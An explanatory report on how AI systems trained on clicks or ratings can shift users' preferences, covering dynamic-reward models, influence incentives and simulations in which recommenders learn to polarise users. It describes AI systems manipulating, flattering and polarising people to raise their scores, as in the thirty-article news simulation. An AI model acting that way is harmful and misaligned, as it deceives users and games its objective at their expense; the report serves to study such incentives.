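# How AI Optimizers Shape Human Goals, and What That Means for Specifying Theirs

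## How AI systems get their goals from people

Engineers base the goals of many everyday AI systems on people's choices and ratings. A video app ranks clips by what viewers clicked on before, and a chatbot company tunes its system towards answers that human raters liked. Engineers use these choices and ratings as stand-ins because nobody has managed to define a good evening of videos or a good reply to a question about a divorce. But the systems can also change what people want. After a year with the app, a viewer may want different videos than she did at the start, perhaps partly because of what the app showed her. If the company then reports that viewers are getting what they want, it is hard to tell whether the app served their wishes or changed them.

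In this report, an optimizer is a system that engineers train or select to raise a numerical score. Goal specification means turning what people want into such a score.

### Turning wants into a score

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model." People supply an objective, and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. Russell points out that much of modern technology works this way. Control engineers minimize a cost function when they design an autopilot, and economists maximize utility. The mathematician Norbert Wiener identified the weakness of this approach in 1960, warning that if people cannot easily interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

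In AI, the objective is usually a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives these numbers, and shifts towards the actions that bring a higher total.

A witness told the US Senate Commerce Committee that a service may hold billions of items and has to pick the "best" ones for one user at one moment, but that no fundamental principle defines "best". So the company behind the video app picks something it can measure. A common choice is click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item when it appears. A click counts as 1 and no click as 0. Engineers train a program on past logs to predict that probability for each viewer and video, and the app shows the videos with the highest predictions. The app logs whether the viewer clicks or scrolls past, and the engineers retrain the program on the longer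 log. Some recommenders instead use reinforcement learning, with the total clicks over a series of visits as the score.

Giving a chatbot a goal takes more steps, because a conversation has no obvious click to count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes the general method as learning a reward function from people, then optimizing it. For chatbots, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

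1. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, many thousands of times over.
2. Engineers fit a second program, the reward model, which gives every answer a number. They adjust it until the answers that raters picked tend to get the higher numbers.
3. The chatbot produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards answers with high scores.

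The second step often rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the model assumes that

ln( P(rater picks A) / P(rater picks B) ) = r(A) − r(B).

If A and B have equal scores, raters are equally likely to pick either one. If A scores one point higher, they pick A about 73% of the time. The third step needs no human raters because the reward model replaces them. Companies can later collect new ratings, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down from ordinary users, and repeat the steps.

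### What a click leaves out

Clicks and ratings are behaviour, which often doesn't match a person's preferences, meaning how they rank outcomes. Suppose a viewer clicks on a video about a miracle diet because she would rather be thinner (a preference) and thinks the diet might work (a belief). She may also wish she cared less about her weight, which is a meta-preference, or a preference about which preferences to have.

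Suppose her clicks on diet videos double over the next month. Two different changes could produce the same log. A video may have convinced her that the diet works, which changed her belief but not what she wants. Or a month of such videos may have made thinness matter more to her, which changed her preference in a direction she had hoped to avoid.

People's behaviour can also fail to reflect their preferences because they make mistakes. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A program that assumed the player was perfectly rational would have to infer that the player wanted to lose. Russell concludes that a machine that learns from behaviour needs a model of how people actually think, including how they make mistakes.

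People's preferences come in layers that can conflict. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) separates immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. It counts preferences about which motives should govern one's actions as long-term commitments. A click takes less than a second, so it probably captures immediate wants better than it captures the other layers.

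The formal literature does not always distinguish beliefs from desires. Carroll and colleagues model a person with a single variable, the "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates an outcome. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but it means that a result about changing "reward functions" could be about a change in beliefs or a change in desires.

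### The assumption that preferences hold still

Most methods of this kind learn one reward function and keep it. As Carroll and colleagues set it out, the training objective is a sum over time steps,

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …,

where s is the situation and a is what the system does. The same R appears in every term. It has no date on it and does not depend on the person's state of mind, so the sum makes sense as a measure of what a person wants only if the person evaluates things the same way throughout.

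Both examples break that condition in practice. A reward model that engineers fitted to ratings from March still scores answers by the raters' March standards in November. The video app measures new clicks at each visit, but a yearly total adds January's clicks to December's as if the user's standards had stayed the same.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant can follow the earlier Alice or the later one, and a single reward function for "Alice" does not determine which it should follow.

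Assuming that a person's preferences are fixed does no harm for many purposes. A route planner can safely be designed as if a driver who wants to get home quickly today will want the same tomorrow. The assumption causes problems when a system deals with the same person for months on matters where people change their minds. Kanwal and Tran wrote in January 2026 that most approaches to AI alignment still treat human preferences as fixed targets.

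Russell's alternative to the standard model does not fully solve this problem. He proposes machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. In the simplest version, the human has a single fixed reward function, which the machine does not know. Learning fixed preferences is a different problem from dealing with preferences that change, and Russell lists the second as an open research question. He asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035, or some average of the two. He does not treat change as a defect, since babies are born without the rich preferences of adults and must get them from somewhere.

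### Answers that depend on how one asks

Older research gives reason to doubt that people have a fixed ranking of preferences. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that people often construct their preferences as they answer a question, from whatever it brings to mind.

The best-known evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance to lose 24. The riskier bet gave a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance to lose 5. Each chip was worth 25 cents, and both bets had an average gain of 9 chips. The gamblers first chose the bet they would rather play, and later named the lowest price they would sell each one for. They chose the two bets about equally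 often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

If people simply had a ranking and reported it, the two questions should have produced the same order. Slovic argues that a question about price draws attention to the amounts of money, while a choice draws attention to the chances of winning. He and two colleagues tested this by replacing cash prizes with things like a cinema pass or a dinner for two, so that prices and prizes no longer came in the same unit. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%, as his explanation predicted.

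The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result in 1979. They used real incentives and a list of thirteen possible flaws to control for, but found the reversals again. Later teams eliminated the reversals, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, and someone who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up faces no such penalty.

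Clicks, watch time, star ratings and choices between two answers are different ways of asking people what they prefer, and the casino result gives no reason to expect them to agree. That result does not show that people have no preferences at all, because the two bets were worth the same on average, and people would be expected to have least to go on in such a case. Some constructed preferences also fade quickly. In the two experiments in Simon (2008), people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision and then returned to where they had started, within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in the other. A rating collected during such a decision could therefore record a preference that the rater soon loses.

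### Drift without any AI

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how much people's answers change when nobody is trying to change them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), they showed people two hypothetical kidney patients and asked which one should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past drinking and time on the waiting list.

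Of the 1,410 participants, the analysis covers the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons. The same six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients in a new order each time so that participants would not recognize them. Each person therefore answered each of these six comparisons six to ten times.

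On average, people departed from their own majority answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. The maximum possible is 50%, because a majority answer is one a person gives at least half the time, so a rate of 20% is much less consistent than it sounds. People were most consistent when nearly all the features favoured one patient and least consistent when the features pulled in different directions. This fits the idea that people construct their preferences most when the choice is close.

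Some of the instability reflected change over time rather than momentary variation. The researchers also fitted a small statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checked how well the models agreed. Agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Models trained on participants' own earlier answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. When the researchers trained models on one session and tested them on later ones, errors for the unstable group increased with time in three of four cases.

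Many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they cared about, and Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right. The study is also limited because its participants were laypeople judging invented patients over a few days.

Because no AI advised anyone in this study, it gives a rough idea of how much people's answers drift without an optimizer acting on them. Drift of this size means that the target was never quite fixed. It also makes influence harder to prove, because a change in what users choose or rate can be attributed to the system only if it differs from the change that would have happened anyway.

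### The argument in four premises

Russell stated the worry early and forcefully in *Human Compatible*. Social media companies typically design their algorithms to maximize click-through. The obvious way to do that is to show people what they like, but an algorithm can also change people's preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict. Russell added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he blamed such algorithms for the resurgence of fascism, among other things. A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum called the claim bold and surprising and asked what evidence there was for it. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell still held that the algorithms learn to manipulate people, but wrote only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization.

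The underlying argument does not need the politics, and it applies to chatbots as well as to feeds:

1. Engineers take the system's goal from what people choose, rate or say.
2. The system's outputs change what people choose, rate and say, partly by changing what they want.
3. Some of these changes raise the score.
4. Training on the score finds them.

So a high score does not show that the system served the goals people had, or goals they would endorse.

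An AI system can change people without intending to. Training keeps whatever adjustments raise the system's score, regardless of why the score rose. A video app can get more clicks because its predictions improved, or because its viewers settled into a narrow taste that is easy to predict. A chatbot's ratings can rise because its answers got better, or because its users came to expect agreement and now rate it more highly (researchers call a model's habit of flattering people at the expense of accuracy sycophancy). Russell's *If We Succeed* describes the danger slightly differently, as a machine that might gradually mould people's preferences until they are easier to satisfy. Being predictable is different from being easy to satisfy, but either change in users can raise the score.

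People may welcome some of the changes an app makes to what they want. One viewer might discover jazz through the app, click twice as much as before, and be glad of it. Another might discover online gambling the same way, also click twice as much, and wish she had never installed the app. Click totals can't distinguish the two cases because they don't record what the viewers wanted beforehand or what they think of the change now.

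## Satisfying a preference and changing it

To tell whether a music app satisfied a listener's taste or changed it, we need a record of how she judged music while using the app and an estimate of how she would have judged it without the app. Click totals don't provide this information. Carroll and colleagues represent both sets of judgments in a formal model, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP).

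### A reward function for each state of mind

Engineers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). It has four parts: the states s the world can be in, the actions a the system can take, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and one reward function R. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions.

A DR-MDP adds the person. Each of her possible cognitive states gets the symbol θ (theta), and the transition function becomes

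T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

where the primes mark the next time step. One action can therefore change the situation, the person, or both. In place of a single R, there is a reward function R_θ for every θ, so the same event can get two different scores. A ten-year-old might give a strict piano lesson −5, while the pianist she grows into might give that same lesson +5. An MDP has room for only one of these numbers.

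In these terms, a system satisfies a preference when it brings about a situation that scores well under the person's θ. It changes a preference when it alters the part of θ that consists of preferences.

### Influence as a difference from doing nothing

Some changes in θ could happen without the system, so Carroll and colleagues compare what happens with what would have happened under an inaction policy, π_noop (short for "no operation"), which does nothing at every step. Let ξ be the sequence of a person's cognitive states, θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, up to the horizon, the number of steps that the objective counts.

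- The baseline is P(ξ | π_noop), the probability of each sequence when the system does nothing.
- A policy π influences the person if P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π_noop).
- An objective creates an influence incentive if P(ξ | π*) ≠ P(ξ | π_noop) for every policy π* that maximizes it.

Under these definitions, a system can influence people by keeping their preferences the same. Suppose a fourteen-year-old would have grown out of prank videos by sixteen, but a steady supply of them from his video app keeps him watching. The app has influenced him because his unchanged taste differs from the baseline. Under the last definition, an objective creates an influence incentive only if every system that maximizes it influences people. If designers can maximize the objective equally well without influence, there is no such incentive, although the system they end up with may still influence people.

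The definitions give only a yes or a no. To measure size, Kanwal and Tran calculate the distance between a person's preferences under the system and under a baseline policy at each step, then add up the distances. When nobody can observe the preferences directly, they suggest comparing what people would choose in one fixed situation. A music service could offer the same 20 songs to people who had used its recommender for a year and to people who had not, and compare how often each group picked each song.

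Such a comparison needs groups of listeners because a single listener has only one history. The baseline is also a range of possible changes in taste, each with some probability, so one listener's change is weak evidence of what caused it.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the definitions with Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he is his original self at the next step, even if he was a conspiracy theorist before. Nothing else in his world changes.

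Original Bob gives −100 to a step of conspiracy theories and +10 to a step of nothing. Converted Bob gives +100 to the conspiracy theories and −100 to nothing. (The scores for doing nothing come from a second example in the paper's appendix, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.)

Suppose the objective adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, much as a recommender might add up clicks. The first batch of conspiracy theories scores −100, because original Bob is the one who scores it. Each later batch scores +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. Doing nothing gives totals of +10, +20 and +30. The best policy over one or two steps is to leave Bob alone, but over three or more it is to convert him, so the objective creates an influence incentive. (A table in the appendix lists this influence as optimal at every horizon,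 but the numbers and the main text both show that it becomes optimal only at three steps.) Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general theorem about long horizons.

The result depends on letting each Bob score only the steps he lives through. A single Bob could instead score all three steps, including those the other Bob lives through. Original Bob doesn't want conspiracy theories even in a future where he likes them, while converted Bob always wants them, even if he stops believing them.

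| Who scores the three steps | System always does nothing | System always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob throughout | +30 | −300 |
| Converted Bob throughout | −300 | +300 |
| Whichever Bob exists at each step | +30 | +100 |

The system's best policy for original Bob is to do nothing, while its best policy for converted Bob is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. No policy is best for both, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous when no single policy is optimal under the reward function of every θ that the person could reach.

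Most readers will side with original Bob. Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers in a second example, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. Tired Diana values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Energized Diana values a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is too tired to want it. Many people would side with the changed self here, although overriding tired Diana's wish to be left alone is arguably paternalistic. Because the two examples share every number, no formula that uses only the numbers can favour both original Bob and energized Diana. Any reason for treating them differently has to come from outside the model, for instance from how the system caused the change.

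In the Bob example, original Bob could give the first step a much worse score to reflect how bad he thinks becoming a conspiracy theorist is, but a score of −1,000 would only move the turning point from 3 steps to 13. If original Bob may raise his penalty as the horizon grows, converted Bob may raise his rewards in reply, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this escalation never ends. They also question whether a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, which the running total assumes.

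### Why it doesn't help to put θ in the state

Someone who knows MDPs may suspect that the new model is unnecessary, because Bob's state of mind could be treated as one more fact about the world, like the battery level of his phone. A single reward function R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′) would then cover everything.

The mathematics allows this, but the designer still has to write down R. When Bob goes from original to converted, his earlier and later selves disagree about how good that step was, and R must give it one number. The obvious choice is to score each step by the preferences Bob has at its start. But this gives the same running total that favoured converting him, and Carroll and colleagues object that it ignores θ′ arbitrarily. If the designer leaves the choice open instead, she still has to decide how to score the step.

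Scoring each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment can even favor a policy that both the original and the changed self would reject. In another of their examples, the original self gives inaction 5 points and influence 0, while the changed self gives inaction 25 and influence 20. Both prefer inaction at every step. Over three steps, inaction earns 15 points, but influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the changed self scores both actions higher than the original self does.

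Carroll and colleagues prove that once designers have decided how to score every possible history, they can always rewrite a DR-MDP as an ordinary MDP, so the extra notation adds no computational power. It is useful because designers must state whose evaluation they are maximizing. The paper compares eight possible choices.

### Serving, side effects and steering

A system that changes people may do so for different reasons. A music service could be involved in any of the following.

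- **Serving a preference.** A listener loves Brazilian guitar, and the service finds her an album that she had missed.
- **Shifting a preference as a side effect.** Some of those albums feature a cello, and she comes to like the cello. The service would have scored just as well if she hadn't.
- **Shifting a preference because the score rewards it.** The score is total hours of listening. People who come to want music in the background all day play more hours, so training settles on playlists that encourage the habit. Nobody at the company asked for this.
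- **Shifting a preference because the operator wants to.** A record label pays the service to create fans for a new singer, and engineers add that goal to the score.

The definition of an influence incentive covers all of these except serving a preference, provided every best policy has the effect. Carroll and colleagues include side effects on purpose. In their example, a system is rewarded only for acting at random, and its random actions happen to change people. They say this objective creates an influence incentive, even though changing people earns no reward.

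Earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues used a narrower test, which is roughly whether the system could get a different score if it could also set the person's θ directly. The service that maximizes hours could, by setting every listener to want music all day, but the system that acts at random could not. Carroll and colleagues prefer the broader definition because the narrower approach assumes that side effects are usually fairly harmless, and they cite a simulated recommender by Farquhar and colleagues as evidence against that assumption.

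An engineer needs to know which of these reasons applied because the remedies differ, even if the distinction doesn't matter to a listener who dislikes how her preferences have changed. If the score rewarded influence, changing the score can remove that reward. If the influence was a side effect, it may persist after the change. If the operator wanted the influence, the problem lies with the operator.

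Other cases are harder to classify than the music service. A pupil wants to pass an algebra exam, and her teacher's explanations help her do that. If she comes to enjoy algebra, that could be a side effect, but good teachers hope for it and schools hire them partly to bring it about. A tutoring program that engineers score on minutes of practice might also lead pupils to enjoy the exercises, or equally to enjoy collecting badges, because either kind of enjoyment adds minutes.

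Advertisers often want to change people. But an advert for half-price running shoes, shown to someone who already wants running shoes, changes only her belief about the price and helps her get what she wants. Suppose an advertiser pays an online platform for each sale, and the platform's program finds that some people buy more after they have become anxious about their looks. The program's score then rewards making them anxious, although the advertiser asked only for sales.

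Someone who sees a therapist about a fear of crowds wants to change how she evaluates crowds, so the therapist serves her meta-preference by changing her θ. A DR-MDP can't express this directly, because R_θ scores situations and actions but not changes from one θ to another. Her wish to change appears only indirectly, if she gives high scores to what the therapist does. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest letting reward functions score changes in θ as well.

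They also note that influence may be the main purpose of a therapy chatbot or an educational assistant. Influence alone therefore can't count against a system, and deciding whether it is manipulation requires a separate test.

### Beliefs, moods and preferences in one variable

θ is broad because Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method produces when it learns how she would currently score every event. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want a second one, and the method might record this as a new reward function. Carroll and colleagues agree that fullness and changed beliefs generally shouldn't count as changes in reward, but they keep θ broad because they doubt that anyone can reliably separate its components.

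This makes the Bob example harder to interpret. Becoming a conspiracy theorist is at least partly a change in belief, but it may also involve a change in taste, and the model's numbers are the same either way. Perhaps Bob now thinks that NASA staged the moon landing, and would return to his original scores if he learned the truth. In that case the system deceived him, and a designer could in principle score every step by what Bob would say if his beliefs were correct, an option Carroll and colleagues mention. Or perhaps Bob has come to enjoy the excitement and the company of other believers. Correcting his facts would not undo that, and his earlier and later selves would still disagree about what is worth watching.

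A LessWrong post investigating when agents may be incentivized to change people's beliefs uses a very similar equation. In it, the reward a person intends at the next step depends on the reward she intends now, the state of the world and the agent's action. The action might be a convincing argument. Her beliefs might also change because an open door lets her see into the next room. If θ includes beliefs, showing someone the next room can count as influence, and so can telling a patient the truth about her medication that she would not otherwise have learned.

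A difference in θ between users and non-users therefore shows that the system affected how people evaluate things, but not necessarily that it changed their preferences. To test for that change, researchers could give both groups the same facts before asking them to choose, and see how much of the difference remains. Even then, as Carroll and colleagues argue, deciding what counts as a belief and what counts as a preference involves value judgements.

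### When there is no "nothing" to compare with

The inaction policy is easy to define for Bob but not in most other cases, because a feed has to show something from the start. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, reasoning that a recommender based on upvotes, such as Reddit's, would show it by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary. Chatbots raise the same difficulty, since not answering someone who asks about her divorce is also a response.

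Researchers who study social media feeds have compared them with several baselines. The most common may be a feed that shows the newest posts first, but studies have also used a different recommender, random recommendations, or no platform at all. The choice of baseline can change the result. Suppose 40% of people count politics among their main interests after a year with a ranked feed, 40% after a year with a newest-first feed, and 25% after a year without the platform. Then using the platform raised the share by 15 percentage points, but ranking the feed had no effect on it.

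Long use causes a further problem, because the baseline starts from the person as she is when measurement begins. Bob returns to his original self as soon as the system stops, but if his conversion were permanent, an auditor who started measuring after it would find the same converted Bob whether or not the system acted. By the definition, there would be no influence. Many people have used recommenders since childhood, and their friends use them too. Switching the system off for a month would show what these people are like after a month without it, but not what they would have been like if they had never used it.

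Carroll and colleagues accept that the inaction policy is hard to define in practice. They reply that other AI safety work makes a similar assumption, that the comparison is still useful for theory, and that researchers have tried to approximate it. They add that designers should be more cautious about influence where inaction is especially hard to define. This is a good defence of the paper, which aims to show that common objectives can go wrong even in simple cases with a clear baseline. It is less useful to someone auditing an existing product, who needs to know what to measure.

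Kanwal and Tran let whoever applies their measure choose the baseline policy, which need not be inaction. They write that cultural and developmental context affects which baseline is appropriate. In some contexts it may be minimal intervention. Leaving the baseline open makes the choice visible, but it also gives whoever makes it a lot of control over the result. A company could use last year's version of its recommender as the baseline and truthfully report that this year's version has almost no influence.

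## Why optimization can favour changing the user

A video app's predictions become more accurate when its viewers become easier to predict. Suppose a viewer splits her clicks evenly between five genres. The app's best guess about the genre of her next click is right 20% of the time. If 80% of her clicks later go to football, the app can guess football every time and be right 80% of the time, even though nobody has improved its software.

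Some tastes are also easier to supply. An app with 40 videos about Hungarian folk dance and two million about football will soon run out of things to show a folk dance fan. Other tastes bring people back more often. Someone who wants to fix a dripping tap leaves once it's fixed, but someone who follows celebrity feuds may return every evening. A score based on clicks or hours watched will be higher for the football fan and the feud follower, so a recommendation that makes other viewers more like them will raise the score later.

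Training can find such recommendations without anyone looking for them:

1. The app varies what it shows, partly at random, because it can't learn about videos that it never shows.
2. Some new viewers who happen to see football highlights develop a taste for football.
3. Those viewers click more over the following weeks.
4. The training method credits some of the later clicks to the early highlights.
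5. The app shows early highlights to more new viewers.

The program can do this without any concept of taste, using only a record of what it showed and what happened afterwards. Most technical work on the problem concerns the fourth step, because engineers often don't know exactly which later clicks their training method credits to which recommendations.

### Incentives that training may or may not find

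*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named the general phenomenon. A distributional shift is a change in the data that a program receives. For example, the first snow causes a distributional shift for a crash predictor trained in summer. A shift is auto-induced when the program's own behaviour causes it, as when a recommender makes its users keener on football.

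A recommender can shift its data by changing who uses it. A news service that runs inflammatory stories may drive away moderate readers, and its predictions may improve because the remaining readers are more alike. The service can also change what the same readers click on. Accuracy rises either way, so a company that looks only at accuracy can't tell whether its readers changed their minds or left.

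Shifts of this kind can be useful. People install collision alarms because a good one makes the crashes it predicts less common. The problem is that standard methods for learning to predict assume that predictions don't affect later data, and companies use these methods where predictions do affect it.

Krueger and colleagues separate several things that people may mean when they say that a system has an incentive to change its users:

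- The incentive is present if changing users would raise the score.
- It is revealed if the training method would learn to change users more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience. Otherwise it is hidden.
- It is pursued if the trained system actually does it.

Suppose a news app predicts some types of reader better than others. It then has an incentive to drive away the readers it predicts poorly. If training rewards only the current click, that incentive may stay hidden, because the benefit comes later. A different training method might reveal it. Even then, the app might not drive readers away, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which articles would do so, or because changing readers' interests raises the score more.

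As Carroll and colleagues define it, an influence incentive is a property of the objective and the people. Whether training reveals the incentive also depends on the learning method, so engineers can't tell from the objective alone.

### The same loss, a different result

To show this, Krueger and colleagues built a unit test, a task simple enough that a single behaviour decides whether a program passes. At each step, the program predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The loss, which training is designed to reduce, is the squared error, so the best prediction for the current step is zero for both numbers.

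The task also lets the program make its next prediction easier. If the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number at the next step will be exactly 0. Otherwise, the first number will vary. Predicting just over 0.5 instead of 0 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but if the first number normally has a variance of 1, for example, it removes an expected error of 1 from the next step. The program can therefore lower its long-run error by deliberately making a bad prediction. Krueger and colleagues count this as failing the test, since they want a program that predicts well without making its own task easier.

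The program almost never failed with ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error. The error at the next step does not affect the adjustment, so the second prediction moves back towards 0.

Then the researchers added population-based training, a method that engineers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many copies of a program side by side. At fixed intervals, it ranks the copies, replaces the worst 20% with duplicates of the best 20%, and randomly alters every copy's settings. The duplicates inherit both the settings of the better copies and what those copies have learned.

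Because the numbers are random, a copy's second prediction sometimes drifts above 0.5. That copy has an easier first number to predict and is more likely to rank well at the end of the interval. Population-based training duplicates it, and the bad prediction spreads. With large populations, the programs often failed the test. Larger populations and shorter intervals raised the failure rate, as Krueger and colleagues had expected, since larger populations contain more unusual copies and shorter intervals mean more rounds of selection.

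The loss function stayed the same throughout, so an engineer who added population-based training to save herself some tuning could reasonably have thought she had not changed the program's goal.

The researchers also built a toy news recommender. In this simulation, showing an article always increases that type of reader's interest in the topic, and readers become more or less likely to return depending on how much the article interests them. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The mix of readers changed faster too, and typically only one type remained after a few hundred steps. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those with population-based training caused more change than equally accurate ones without it, while below 60% they caused less. Krueger and colleagues suggest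 that only fairly capable recommenders could exploit the incentive to change readers. They also tried moving programs between environments during training, which greatly reduced failures in the unit tests but did not work well for the news recommender.

### From recommendation to opinion to click

Population-based training revealed an incentive that gradient descent had hidden. Reinforcement learning usually aims to credit actions with their later effects, so such an incentive is less hidden there. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) analysed the reinforcement learning case with causal influence diagrams in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*.

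A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Squares stand for decisions, circles for uncertain facts about the world, and diamonds for rewards. An arrow into a square shows what information is available when the program makes that decision. Any other arrow means that the item it starts from affects the item it points to.

The simplest diagram of a recommender has a square for each recommendation, a circle for the record of recent clicks, and a diamond for the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that it leaves out the opinions and interests that the record doesn't show. Two students might click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because his friends are in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. So the diagram needs another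 circle for users' opinions and interests, and an arrow to it from the recommendations, because what people read can change what interests them.

The revised diagram contains two kinds of path from a recommendation to a reward:

- recommendation → clicks → reward
- recommendation → opinion → later clicks → reward

Designers want the program to use the first path, by finding articles that people will like. But the program could also raise its reward through the second path, by changing people's opinions. Researchers say that there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable when a path from a decision to a reward runs through that variable.

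If the diagram has no such path, the program cannot gain from influencing users. A path shows only that gain is possible, because the program must also be able to change opinions in a direction that brings more clicks. When it can, Kasirzadeh and Evans call "user tampering" learnable. They say that a system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations don't change preferences. This is close to what Krueger and colleagues mean by pursuing an incentive.

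Designers can't easily remove the second path by hiding information from the program. The arrow from opinion to later clicks exists because people click on what interests them. If designers left past clicks out of the record, the program couldn't learn which recommendations worked. The program also doesn't have to alter its reward function, because a click is worth one point both before and after a reader changes her mind, and she clicks more often afterwards. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that several existing remedies for programs that tamper with their own reward functions don't apply here, because those remedies assume that the hidden quantity doesn't affect what the program later observes.

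### Thirty political articles

Kasirzadeh and Evans then simulated a small political news service. The program makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. Each simulated user consists of three numbers, the probabilities of clicking on an article from each source.

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
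|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, her probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. A right-wing user's probability of clicking on right-wing articles changes in the same way when she sees a left-wing article. Neither probability can rise above 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that seeing opposing views on social media can increase political polarization.

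The program's only inputs are how many articles it has recommended from each source and how many of them the user clicked on, so it has no direct access to these probabilities. It uses Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward for each action in each situation and corrects the estimates as rewards come in.

After training, the researchers ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each user. For left-wing users, the program recommended centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of each episode, which helped it identify the user. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half, it mostly recommended left-wing articles to users who had by then become more left-wing. It did the opposite with right-wing users.

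The centrist user, to whom the polarization rule doesn't apply, was the exception. The program gave this user articles that matched their initial tastes, which is good evidence that it had learned whom it could change and wasn't just following a fixed schedule. It also used the three-phase strategy on users not included in its training, including an extremely left-wing one with click probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05.

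The size of the gain is less clear. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained program with two simpler policies. The first always recommended at random, while the second did so for the first third of the episode and then stuck with whichever source had the highest click rate. They report that the second policy earned similar rewards to the trained program. They consider the result more worrying for this reason, because repeated training runs still arrived at the polarizing strategy.

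But the comparison doesn't show how much polarizing users helped. Ten random recommendations will include about three from the opposing source, so the cruder policy also polarized its users a little and benefited from it. A policy that never showed partisans the other side would have made a better comparison.

### When influence pays for itself

The program gave up clicks in the second quarter to get more in the second half. Suppose that changing a person costs C points once and then brings an extra g points at every later step. After n of these later steps, the net gain is

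n × g − C,

which is positive once n is greater than C/g. If the change costs 20 clicks and brings 2 extra clicks a day, it breaks even after 10 days and pays from the eleventh day on.

The strong-left user in the simulation is an example. Kasirzadeh and Evans specify only that the polarization factor averages more than 1, so suppose it is always 1.1, and that the program has already identified the user as strong-left. Seven right-wing articles raise her probability of clicking on left-wing ones from 0.40 to the maximum of 0.75. Showing each of the seven loses 0.3 expected clicks, because her probability of clicking on a right-wing article is only 0.10. So C is 2.1 and g is 0.35, and the strategy breaks even after six subsequent left-wing articles. Over all 30 recommendations it gets about 18 clicks, compared with 12 from showing her only left-wing articles.

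The same arithmetic explains why converting Bob into a conspiracy theorist produces a net gain only at the third step. With his scores, C is 110 and g is 90, so conversion breaks even after 1.2 later steps.

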